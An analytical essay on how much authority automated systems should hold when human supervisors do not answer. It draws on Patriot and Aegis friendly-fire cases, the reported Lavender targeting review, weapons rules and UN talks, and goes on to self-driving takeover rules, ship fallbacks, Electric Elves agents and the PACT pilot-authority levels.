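The first remedies took authority away from the machine and its crew. After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to request permission, so the order effectively removed Patriot from the war. By luck, no more missiles came. An Army briefing recommended operating the systems manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

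The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control, supported by new displays, software and training. It did not consider automatic operation a mistake in itself. The units had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, eight with confirmed success, and the board noted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic protocol.

The general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how the losses had happened, and how a crew could be vigilant at the right time after 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom. Hawley's 2007 report for the Army traces the losses to a chain of earlier decisions. Tests before the war had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training and procedures did not reflect this. Instructors drilled routines, and personnel policy put inexperienced people in key positions. Over 25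 years the crew's job had gradually changed from operating a weapon to supervising one, and nobody had redesigned the training to match. The Army's own board concluded that crews with so little training should not have been operating such a deadly system.

Ten years after that diagnosis, Hawley was less hopeful that better training would make the veto work. The Army had begun using incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. But courses were not much longer, people still moved to other posts before they became proficient, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. He no longer knew what training would be adequate for this kind of supervision, and he thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

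Hawley's view deserves weight, partly because he warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, well before the losses. It is still a judgement rather than a measurement, because two losses in one short campaign cannot show how often a well-trained crew would stop a wrong shot, and he gives no figures from the later tests. He also does not want to abolish automatic operation, which he thinks is necessary when many missiles arrive at once.

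Training would also not have supplied the missing radio link or narrowed the broad missile criteria. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US policy paper, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military has fielded a system, and that certification should therefore come before the contract. The standby rule supports this, because commanders improvised it during a war, on top of software designed for something else, and it failed within eleven days. However, the Air Force's order almost immediately changed who could fire, so authority is easier to change in the field than the quality of the information behind it.

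### Ships whose crews decide

The US Navy's Aegis system has modes much like Patriot's, including one that fires unless someone halts it. Kahn and colleagues describe a Navy culture that prefers human decisions and teaches crews to expect faults in the equipment. That culture did not prevent the cruiser USS Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels, reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

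In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American fighters in the Red Sea. One hit, and the crew ejected; the other missed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found that the captain had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the officer running the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, according to the same article in Air Force Times.

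Neither case compares a veto with consent, and the published extracts do not make clear how much of the Gettysburg's engagement was automatic. Still, the cases suggest that more time and a human decision are not enough. Five minutes is far longer than the windows in the drone experiments, and the warning was very clear.

### Twenty seconds for a name

The best-known claim of hurried review comes from an April 2024 +972 Magazine investigation into Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used to select people on the ground in Gaza as targets. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said the software scored residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said the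 army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

The Israeli military disputed this, saying that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Officers can ignore such rules, so the reply does not settle what happened in practice. One officer's estimate also does not establish an average for everyone who did the job.

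If the officers' account is right, Lavender used brief consent, not a timed veto. Someone had to authorise each strike, and a name that nobody reviewed did not become a target by default. But approval could still be nominal, meaning about as likely for a wrong target as for a right one. Suppose 10 of every 100 names are wrong, and nine of those ten are men. A reviewer who checks only that the target is a man removes one name, leaving 9 wrong names among 99. The reviewer is then 1.1 times as likely to approve a right name as a wrong one, about the same ratio as for silence after the ten-second veto window in the earlier table.

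More careful review would have been slower but feasible. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it takes about 6,200 hours, which twenty analysts could complete in 39 eight-hour days. The extra time would help only if analysts had evidence other than the data that produced the score.

#### Review times in 2025 and 2026

Firm figures for more recent targeting are scarce. Militaries are building more autonomy into their systems, but public information does not always show how far a person was involved in a particular attack, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). An official assurance that a person approves every strike establishes who has authority, but the review could still take two seconds or two days. An unnamed officer's figure is at best evidence of what that officer did.

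For the US war with Iran, as for any other campaign, the number of targets hit is weak evidence of how long people spent reviewing each one unless the military also publishes how many people did the reviewing and when. If an air force strikes 1,000 targets in a day and 20 people review them around the clock, each target can get up to 29 minutes of one reviewer's time. With two reviewers, the limit is under three minutes. Staff may also have examined many of the targets months before the war began.

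### What the rules ask of a veto

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 comes close to a legal definition of a veto. It describes an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system" as one designed so that operators can intervene and stop engagements before unacceptable levels of damage occur, including when the weapon malfunctions. The definition sets no minimum time for intervening and covers only what the design makes possible. It also allows a mistaken first shot, provided the operator can stop further shots before the damage becomes unacceptable. Patriot's automatic mode probably qualifies, because the crew can halt an engagement or abort a missile.

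The directive also requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and calls for training and realistic testing. A veto that crews could not use might fail those requirements. Whether it did would depend largely on who decides what is appropriate. Air-defence systems in Hawley's time had to be under "positive human control", a phrase that nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials declared the requirement met when there was little more than a person sitting at the controls.

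#### Sharkey's five levels

The roboticist Noel Sharkey takes a much stricter view. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, written for states at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, adapts the older scales of automation to attacks:

| Level | The person's part in the attack | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about the target before starting any attack | Ideal |
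| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that a program provides | Acceptable if there is real deliberation |
| 3 | Must approve a target that the program has selected | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a restricted time to veto the program's target | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Has no part in selecting the target or starting the attack | Unacceptable |

Level 4 is management by exception, and level 3 is management by consent. One of Sharkey's two main reasons for rejecting the timed veto is that people under time pressure fall back on fast, automatic thinking, which suppresses doubt and builds a story from whatever evidence is in view. Someone thinking this way might see a man firing a rifle and take him for a fighter, because a short veto window leaves no time to look around and see that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats.

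The other reason is legal. Sharkey argues that a weapon that attacks unless someone objects undermines the presumption in the laws of war that civilians are protected. This objection would apply even if the veto window lasted a whole day. It also applies to level 4 but not to level 3, whereas the psychological reason applies to both, since a hurried person can approve a target as thoughtlessly as she can fail to veto one.

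Sharkey's evidence is weaker than his reasoning. For level 3, he cites Cummings's work on redirecting Tomahawk missiles, which concerns bad advice given to operators whose consent is required, and he offers no comparable experiment on vetoes. His example for level 4 is the two aircraft shot down by Patriot missiles, which he dates to 2004 and blames on the demands of a fast veto. This explanation fits the British account of the Tornado loss poorly, because in that account the Patriot crew chose to launch and waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. The Tornado case does support his broader point about haste and ignored evidence.

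His scheme would also rule out automatic defence against ballistic missiles, where operators often cannot deliberate about each target. Whether such a weapon should be an exception depends on how much a defender could lose by waiting, which can be a great deal under missile attack.

#### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Drafts from its expert group in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Depending on the circumstances, this wording could cover a commander's decision before launch, an operator's approval or a veto, and sets no minimum time for any of them.

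Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, the experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding, Anews reports. The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November with a mandate for the experts to spend two more years developing an instrument and recommending its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, which 163 states had called for in a General Assembly committee a month earlier.

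The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a measure. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. Existing humanitarian law still applies to these weapons and requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, regardless of the length of the veto window.

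### Judgement before the launch

Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer that the focus on the last few seconds is misplaced. A commander may spend hours deciding where a weapon can operate, what kinds of target it may attack and for how long, and on this view, if she decides well, nobody needs to judge each strike as it happens. *AI and Autonomy in War*, a report from the American research organisation CNA, argues that common worries about these weapons overlook the larger process within which militaries use force, and it rates the real risk from those worries as low. Another of its reports, CNA (2018), describes practices that could together act as a safety net.

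This is a serious reply because it moves the judgement to a time when people can think. Many existing weapons also work this way. Some munitions complete an attack by themselves once a person has fired them (CNAS, 2021). A commander who sends such a weapon to attack warships for ten minutes in an otherwise empty stretch of sea has probably judged the attack better than a tired operator who approves a picture of each ship.

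The limits on area and time do much of the work. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, refers to use "sufficiently restricted in time and space", and a simple model shows why the restriction matters. Suppose that something happens in the area about once every 20 hours, at random, that would make an authorised attack wrong. For a weapon that is active for *T* hours, the chance of at least one such event is:

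**P(change) = 1 − e^(−*T*/20)**

At an assumed rate of one such event every 20 hours, the chance of at least one is 2.5 per cent in half an hour, 9.5 per cent in two hours and 45 per cent in twelve. If the commander doubles the area and such events become twice as frequent, the two-hour figure rises to 18 per cent. The actual rate would be far lower in mid-ocean and far higher in a city.

In a hypothetical case, a commander authorises a weapon at 10:00 to attack air-defence radars in a certain valley until noon. Her intelligence shows no civilians nearby. At 10:40, families fleeing from shelling stop to rest beside one of the radars, and at 10:50 the weapon finds that radar and attacks it. The commander judged well on what she knew, and the weapon stayed within its limits. But her assessment of the expected harm assumed that no civilians were nearby, and nobody reassessed it after the families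 arrived.

Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot complete its engagements within the intended time and area to stop or ask an operator. This covers a weapon about to exceed those limits, but not a change in circumstances within them. A shorter authorisation would reduce the risk, and sensors that can detect people might too. Otherwise someone has to call the weapon off. Sharkey requires that a commander be able to react in this way to changes since planning. To do so, she needs a working link to the weapon, and she has to hear about the families and realise that an authorisation she gave forty minutes ago now puts them in danger.

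The Patriot losses show how judgements made in advance can fail. The Tornado had several layers of protection, including identification signals, rules of engagement and published return routes. Several of these failed on the same night, and the planners who wrote the return procedures had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. In the F/A-18 case, by Hawley's account, the batteries still had advance permission to fire at ballistic missiles after commanders had put the launchers on standby. Eleven days after the Tornado was shot down, an officer who had lost track of that permission gave the order that let the batteries act on it.

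## What the machine does when nobody answers

A Patriot battery in automatic mode fires if its crew stays silent, because its designers chose firing as the default action. A deadline settles when a machine stops waiting for its supervisor, but someone still has to choose what it does next. Suppose an unmanned aircraft on patrol proposes to fly low over a village to photograph a truck, and the operator does not respond. The designers can choose among four defaults:

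| Default | What the aircraft does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Flies to the village | The proposal was wrong |
| Hold | Continues its patrol | The truck drives away |
| Fall back to a safer state | Climbs and circles, or returns to base | It loses both the truck and the patrol |
| Pass the decision on | Sends the proposal to another operator | The second operator is slow or silent too |

Holding and falling back are both forms of default-to-hold, because the aircraft does not carry out its proposal without an answer. They differ in what the aircraft does while it waits. An aircraft that holds continues on its present course, which is safe only if that course is safe.

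Sometimes the announced action is the safer option. Inagaki (2018) describes an airliner system that detects a sudden loss of cabin pressure, warns the crew and starts a countdown to an emergency descent. If nobody cancels, the aircraft descends to an altitude where people can breathe. Silence is a good reason to act here, since a crew short of oxygen may be unable to answer.

Passing the decision on only postpones the choice, because the last person in the chain may not answer either. It also uses up time. In the earlier illustration, a supervisor who is away one time in ten has an 87 per cent chance of finishing within sixty seconds. If she gets thirty seconds and a similar colleague then gets thirty, the chance that one of them finishes rises only to 89 per cent. Alerting both at once and giving each the full sixty seconds raises it to 98 per cent. This assumes that their delays and absences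 are independent, but a radio failure could silence both, and each might leave the announcement to the other.

### Weighing a wrong action against a wrongful delay

Holding can also cause harm, as when an aircraft stays on a course that leads into a storm. Unanswered proposals pile up and become outdated. A detour that was sensible at noon may lead into bad weather by 12:30, so a held proposal should expire after a while instead of remaining open to late approval.

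The better default depends on these costs and on how often the machine is wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is wrong, *Cw* the cost of carrying out a wrong action, and *Cd* the cost of holding when the action was right. Acting by default costs *p* × *Cw* on average, and holding costs (1 − *p*) × *Cd*. The machine should therefore hold when:

***p* × *Cw* > (1 − *p*) × *Cd***

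If 5 per cent of proposals are wrong, there are 19 right ones for every wrong one, so holding when nobody answers is better than acting only if carrying out a wrong proposal does more than 19 times as much harm as delaying a right one. The multiple is 4 at an error rate of 20 per cent and 99 at 1 per cent.

When a machine proposes repointing a camera, a wrong move and a wrongful delay might each lose about two minutes of useful pictures. The ratio of these harms is close to 1, so at an error rate of 5 per cent the camera should move if nobody answers. When it proposes firing on a parked truck, a wrong strike may kill a family, while a wrongful delay may only mean finding the truck again tomorrow. If the wrong strike is 1,000 times as bad as the delay, the machine should hold fire unless fewer than about one proposal in 1,000 is wrong.

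The rule should use the chance of error after the supervisor has stayed silent, which may be lower than the machine's overall error rate. In the earlier example, a sixty-second window left about 11 wrong actions among the 950 right ones. This raises the multiple from 19 to about 85, while a ten-second window raises it only to 21. If a failed action would be 50 times as bad as a delay, the machine should therefore go ahead after an unanswered minute but not after ten unanswered seconds. If the veto exists in name only, the designer should use the machine's overall error rate to choose the default.

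The same applies whenever the supervisor is away from her desk. A machine that can detect her absence could proceed if she is present but doesn't answer, and wait if she is away.

The rule treats both harms as known and assumes that holding back a wrong action does no harm. It also adds up harms that may fall on different people, such as a soldier who needs protection and a family near the target. The law may forbid an attack whatever the total. The rule is most useful for showing which estimates matter. For example, deciding about the camera doesn't require a precise error rate.

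### When the driver does not take over

A car at motorway speed has no neutral state to wait in. SAE International, an engineers' association, publishes a widely used scale of driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver is supposed to respond if it requests a takeover. Under the 2016 definition, the system disengages an appropriate time after the request.

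Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, and Thomas Sheridan studied what happens when the driver does not respond. At 120 km/h a car travels 333 metres in ten seconds, and if the system then switches itself off, nobody is driving.

They compared several designs by expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Let *a* be the benefit when the driver takes over successfully, *b* the benefit when the car brings itself to a safer state, and *c* the cost of a moving car that nobody controls. Let *r* be the chance that the driver takes over in time and *v* the chance that she uses a refusal button, if there is one. The three main designs are then worth:

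- if the system disengages at the deadline, *ra* − (1 − *r*)*c*
- if it does so unless she has refused, *ra* + *vb* − (1 − *r* − *v*)*c*
- if it disengages only once she is driving, *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

With made-up values of *r* = 0.9, *v* = 0.04, *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 20, the results are −1.1, −0.28 and 0.95. The refusal button helps a driver who knows she cannot cope, but not one who is asleep. The third design does best because it never leaves the car without a driver. Inagaki ranked a fourth design, which disengages almost immediately after the request, below the other three.

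The ranking follows almost directly from the assumption that a controlled stop is better than an uncontrolled car. The comparison also assumes that drivers respond equally often under the three main designs, but people who know that the car will look after itself may respond less. This makes little difference with these values, because even if every driver ignored the request, the third design would still be worth 0.5, and the first could match that only if about 98 per cent of drivers took over in time. A more serious problem is that the car may have lost the sensors or brakes it needs to stop safely.

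Inagaki and Sheridan concluded that level 3 as defined in 2016 was not a reasonable goal. They proposed either widening level 3 to include cars that fall back by themselves or adding a level between 3 and 4. SAE's 2014 version had described such a car as "high automation".

#### What the UN rules require

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping, in which a car drives itself on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The driver can take over at any time. The rules first took effect in January 2021, and a United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. When the system needs the driver, the sequence is:

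| Time after the request begins | What the car does |
|---|---|
| At once | Gives a visual signal plus a sound or a physical signal such as vibration, stops any film on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| By 4 seconds | Escalates the warning and adds a physical signal if it has not already given one |
| From 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a minimum risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights |
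| During the manoeuvre | Slows to a stop, normally aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s² |
| After stopping | Keeps the hazard lights on and stays put until the driver acts |

At the maximum permitted speed of 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in the first ten seconds if it doesn't slow down. Braking steadily at 4 m/s² then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The fallback may start after ten seconds, but the driver can still take over while the car is braking, so the exact length of the window is less critical than it would be for a weapon.

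For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit the driver must take, the request has to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. After a severe failure, the manoeuvre may begin at once. The rules allow for the possibility that a badly damaged system can no longer meet the normal requirements, which is the weak point in any default that relies on the machine to make itself safe.

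The car must also monitor whether the driver could answer. It must treat her as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds. If she is deemed unavailable, the car warns her, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must begin the takeover request. A driver who falls asleep at 130 km/h could therefore travel for about a minute, and about two kilometres, before the car stops. The rules can allow this because the system keeps driving competently throughout, whereas a design that relied on the driver to prevent a crash could not allow such a delay.

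Stopping carries its own risk because other drivers may run into a stationary car, so this fallback is safer only relative to the alternatives available at that moment. The original rules limited the system to 60 km/h. The amended version allows higher speeds only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. If the car can't reach a better place, it may still stop in its own lane.

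Cars can also slow down as soon as the request begins, which gives the driver more time. Inagaki and Sheridan found that this could backfire when combined with the best of their designs. If the car would handle the emergency better than the driver, the extra time gives her more opportunity to take over and do worse. Whether the car should give her that time depends on how good her decision is likely to be.

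### One cautious manoeuvre at sea

Stopping does not always make a ship safe. If it stops beside a burning boat, it stays near the fire. Moving away from a hazard can also be dangerous, because a ship that doesn't recognise a diver's flag may hit someone in the water. Christensen and colleagues built a fallback to handle such cases between an alarm and the moment a remote operator takes control.

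Under a draft code for autonomous ships from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, a ship outside its normal operating conditions enters a predefined fallback state and notifies the operator. The operator must be able to override the navigation system at any time, and the system may not change the voyage plan without approval.

In the prototype, a fast monitor raises an alarm when the camera image differs from what the vessel has encountered before. Software marks the water in the image and draws a few short paths that stay on it. A vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text, then picks one path or keeps the vessel where it is. The vessel follows that choice until the operator overrides it with a joystick or the alarm clears. It can make a short detour around a fire, but it cannot reroute itself to another port.

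Christensen and colleagues tested the method on 40 harbour scenes. Models that responded in under ten seconds performed nearly as well at scene understanding as slower ones. The system's choices matched human judgements better than simple geometry-only rules did, such as staying put or holding course. In scenes with fires, the system increased the vessel's distance from the danger. In a trial on the water, the whole sequence worked, from alarm to manoeuvre to human control.

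The results are better evidence for the idea than for its safety. Agreement with people who judged pictures of a harbour does not show how often the manoeuvre would prevent an accident, and one successful run cannot rule out rare failures. The design must also specify what the vessel does while the model is working. At five knots it covers about 26 metres in ten seconds, which may be too far in a crowded harbour.

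The limits on what the model can choose are the most useful part of the design. If the model misreads a scene, it can still only pick a short path over water, which the operator can interrupt. Under the earlier rule, this makes acting without an answer easier to justify, even at the same error rate, because a wrong action does less harm. A wrong path can still be dangerous, since a diver may be under the water it crosses.

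### When waiting may kill

Defenders of automatic action give the example of a missile heading for a ship. If the crew does not answer in time and the defences hold fire, the crew may die. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, explains that the US Navy's Aegis system has a fully automatic mode because operators may not have time to complete the necessary steps.

The cost rule supports this argument in some conditions. Suppose that holding fire against a real missile would kill 20 sailors on average, and that a mistaken shot would kill the two people in a friendly fighter. If only lives are counted, firing by default is better unless more than 91 per cent of alarms are false. If the object might instead be an airliner with 300 people aboard, a mistaken shot would kill 15 times as many people as wrongly holding fire, and holding is better once more than about 6 per cent of alarms are false.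 The same ship may therefore need to fire by default when under missile attack on an empty ocean, and to hold fire by default near a civilian air route.

If nobody answers, the system should fire near the last moment at which a shot would still work, with a margin for launch delays and perhaps for a second attempt. For example, if a missile is a minute away and an interceptor launched thirty seconds later would still stop it, the system need not fire immediately. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down. This approach partly answers the incoming-missile objection, because the crew keeps most of the available time without giving up the defence. It fails if missiles arrive so close together that waiting for each one would leave no time for the next.

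Acting without a human response is easier to justify for other machines than for weapons, because their mistakes do less harm. Inagaki describes a system in combat aircraft that warns a pilot who is about to hit the ground. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does nothing more. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and flies the recovery. A false alarm might spoil a manoeuvre or an attack run, but waiting for an unconscious pilot would destroy the aircraft.

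Inagaki also discusses a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. After a warning that the ground was close, the pilots began an escape manoeuvre but did not retract the speed brakes, panels they had extended earlier to help the aircraft descend. He argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash. Pilots rarely want maximum thrust and speed brakes together, so such a system would seldom retract the brakes wrongly.

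#### One or two seconds on the runway

When an engine fails during take-off, the pilot has no way to pause and must either stop on the remaining runway or continue into the air and make an emergency landing. The standard rule is to stop below a calculated decision speed, known as V1, and to continue at or above it. The pilot may have only one or two seconds to recognise the alarm, understand it, decide and begin to brake.

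Inagaki built a probabilistic model of this choice in which the alarm could be false, the pilot could misread the situation or hesitate, and wrong or late decisions varied in how much harm they did. Well below V1, leaving the decision to the pilot worked better in the model. Very close to V1, giving the computer authority worked better if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine had failed. Between those speeds, the better choice depended on the circumstances.

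Part of the pilot's delay comes from the display. "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" afterwards, so the pilot has to work out which applies. Inagaki suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. In experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than with a system that moved authority between pilot and computer. This is better evidence for automatic action than the missile example, because the experiments compared automatic action with helping the human. The model's exact boundaries still depend on the assumed losses and error rates.

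Inagaki also reports a computer simulation of a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator. It compared three arrangements for the emergency steps: requiring approval, allowing a timed veto, and acting before informing the operator. The timed veto gave the shortest expected completion time, but acting first put the least mental load on the operator. The simulation used modelled operators, so it is evidence about speed and workload but not about whether real people would catch a wrong step.

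In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) studied automation that can take authority when time is short. They call it necessary and effective for safety but are unsure whether people will accept it. Operators who distrust such a system may switch it off and lose its protection.

### Buying time before deciding

When nobody answers, the machine can sometimes move the deadline instead of acting or holding as soon as the window closes. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software agents that did this for a research group at the University of Southern California. The Electric Elves project gave each user an agent named Friday, which rescheduled meetings, found presenters and ordered meals. The agents reached users through desktop computers, mobile phones and Palm handhelds.

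An agent often had to work out whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time. She knew the answer, but asking interrupted her, and she might not reply. The agent might not know whether she had seen the message. Scerri and colleagues first tried a rigid choice between deciding alone and handing the decision to the user. They report that this approach failed dramatically, because the agent or user in control might decide badly or not decide in time for everyone else.

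A simple timeout keeps the machine from waiting forever, but it can also make the machine do the opposite of what the user wants. Suppose the agent Friday messages its user five minutes before a meeting to ask whether she is coming. She is hurrying across campus to get there and doesn't look at her phone. When the meeting is due to start, Friday treats her silence as a no and cancels the meeting, so she arrives at an empty room.

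Scerri and colleagues instead had the agent plan a sequence of steps. It could ask the user and wait, tell the other participants that the meeting would start later, wait again, and decide for itself only if she still had not answered. The delay inconveniences the others but gives her more time to reply.

An example with invented numbers shows when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose a meeting is due to begin and the supervisor has not replied to the agent. If the agent guesses, it has a 30 per cent chance of a mistake that loses 100 points, so guessing loses 30 points on average. Leaving everyone in the room without a decision loses 60. Announcing a fifteen-minute delay loses 5, and the supervisor has a 50 per cent chance of replying in each five minutes. The agent will then have to guess only one time in eight, which adds about 4 points to the average loss and brings the total to about 9.

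Delaying is by far the best choice with these figures, but it would be worse than guessing if its penalty were more than about 26 points, as it might be if ten people had to rearrange their afternoons. One planned delay may also be less disruptive than several short ones, since everyone gets a new starting time with each delay.

Scerri and colleagues chose the steps using a Markov decision process, a mathematical method that finds the best action in each situation by weighing the probabilities and penalties of possible sequences of events. In their experiments, agents decided without the user more often when the penalty for rearranging was very low or very high than when it was moderate. The arithmetic above explains the result for high penalties, where the agent has too much to lose by waiting for the user. The result for low penalties is less intuitive, and it shows that reducing the penalty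 for delay does not always leave more decisions to people.

The group used the system for more than six months, during which it made many thousands of decisions about when to ask, wait or act. Scerri and colleagues report that these decisions were consistently sensible, but they built the system and at least one of them also used it. The stakes were also low, because a wrongly cancelled meeting can usually be fixed with an apology and a new appointment.

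The same approach can work for machines when more is at stake, if their surroundings allow a delay. An unmanned aircraft can circle before reaching a target, and a ship can slow down before entering a narrow channel. The approach does not work against an incoming missile, because the crew cannot delay its arrival.

Some Electric Elves users still wanted to make certain decisions themselves, however sensible the agent's plan might be. Scerri and colleagues therefore added constraints that let a user forbid or require particular actions by the agent. For example, a user could bar it from ever cancelling a meeting with her boss, even if she never answered.

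## Graded levels of authority

An authority mode is a named setting that fixes which actions a machine may take alone, which it must announce first, and which need a person's approval. An Electric Elves user in effect wrote one when she barred her agent from ever cancelling a meeting with her boss but let it reschedule other meetings. Such a mode lets the same machine work by consent for one action and by exception for another.

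To define a mode fully, a designer has to decide which actions it covers, what the machine does if nobody answers, how long any veto window lasts, what conditions change the setting, and who may change it. The table gives invented settings for four drones on patrol, with one operator who reports to a mission commander.

| Action | Authority | Time to answer | If nobody answers | What changes the setting | Who may change it |
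|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move within the patrol area | Acts, then reports | None | The drone has already moved | Civilian aircraft nearby: needs approval | Operator or computer |
| Jam enemy radar and radio | Needs approval | 30 s, then the request lapses | No jamming | Missile approaching a drone: jams after 5 s unless vetoed | Computer, under a rule the commander set before take-off |
| Track a vehicle by camera | Acts unless vetoed | 15 s | The camera follows the vehicle | Fuel low: needs approval | Operator |
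| Fire | Needs approval | 60 s, then the request lapses | The drone holds fire | Poor radio link: firing disabled | Operator or computer may disable it; only the commander may restore it |

Designers set the defaults by weighing the harm of a wrong action against the harm of a wrongful delay. This is easy for the camera and the weapon but harder for jamming, because the drone can stop transmitting at once but an ambulance crew whose radio call failed cannot get the lost minutes back. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, which depends on what a tool does and what it takes to undo it. A person's approval does not make a strike easier to undo, so designers should judge reversibility before choosing the level of authority.

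The rows also affect one another. A drone that moves freely may fly behind a hill, where the operator's veto over jamming cannot reach it, so it should be allowed to move freely only within radio contact. Because the computer usually picks which vehicle to track, it also determines what the operator is looking at when a request to fire arrives.

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes a personal AI agent whose mode changes can take effect at once if they reduce the machine's authority but need the owner's approval if they expand it. The drone team departs from this rule when a missile approaches, because the computer then gives itself more authority to jam. The commander agreed to this beforehand because there would be no time to ask her. Reducing authority can also do harm. If every move needs approval once a civilian aircraft appears, a drone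 may keep flying straight towards it while waiting for approval, so the designers need to add an exception for avoiding collisions.

Designers must also decide what happens to countdowns already running. If the operator switches tracking from veto to approval with five seconds left, the pending action should wait for her approval, because she may have switched to stop it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, recommends recording who or what controlled the machine, when authority changed, what information supported the change, and whether the recipient actually took over.

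### Two modes in air defence

Patriot has a much coarser scheme, with semi-automatic and automatic modes that differ mainly in what the system does if the operator does not act. The time available to decide depends on how fast the target is approaching and how long the interceptor takes to reach it. If each approval takes ten seconds and a missile arrives every five seconds, an operator in semi-automatic mode can approve engagements against only half of them. Automatic mode can keep up, but it also fires on a friendly aircraft that the computer has mistaken for a missile.

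Under a finer scheme, the system might fire automatically at missiles but require approval for aircraft. That would work only if the computer could tell them apart, and in both of the 2003 losses it reported the aircraft as a missile. Commanders could instead base the setting on information the computer does not have to infer, such as whether friendly flights are due in that sector.

### Contracts between pilot and computer

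British researchers designed a finer scheme for fighter pilots, called PACT, for "pilot authorisation and control of tasks". Taylor, Brown and Dickson, in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a paper for a 2002 symposium, describe six levels, and borrow some of the names from the way army units support one another:

| PACT level | The computer's part | The pilot's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Commanded | None | Does the task |
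| 1 At call | Advises if asked | Keeps full authority |
| 2 Advisory | Advises | Accepts the advice or not |
| 3 In support | Advises, and acts if authorised | Authorises the action |
| 4 Direct support | Advises, and acts unless the pilot revokes the action | May revoke it |
| 5 Automatic | Acts | May interrupt |

Level 3 is management by consent and level 4 is management by exception. As with the older ten-level scale, the label does not specify the length of the veto window.

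Before a flight, the pilot makes a "contract" for each task, which sets its normal level and the levels to which it may change. For example, the computer normally releases chaff, a reflective material that confuses radar, automatically at level 5. When less than 30 per cent of the chaff is left, the contract allows a drop to level 4, where the pilot can revoke a release, or to level 2 or 0, but not to level 3 or 1.

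Taylor and colleagues apply PACT to spatial disorientation, in which a pilot has a false sense of the aircraft's position or motion. Such disorientation accounted for a fifth of the US Air Force's most serious mishaps from 1991 to 2000. In their proposal, sensors monitor the aircraft, the mission and the pilot's body and behaviour. If the pilot knows she is disoriented but cannot recover, the flight controls rise from level 3 to level 4, and the aircraft rights itself unless she revokes the action. Because it does not need her consent, it can do this even if she has lost consciousness.

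A pilot who has not noticed that she is disoriented is harder to help. The ground-collision avoidance system rises only from level 2 to level 3, so it still needs her authorisation, and she has no reason to think anything is wrong. Warnings are supposed to alert her first. Taylor and colleagues expect monitoring the pilot to give only weak signs of trouble in this case, though the aircraft's movements should give stronger ones. They support the proposal with analysis and a mission storyboard, so it is unclear how often the system would take over wrongly.

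### Setting goals and limits in advance

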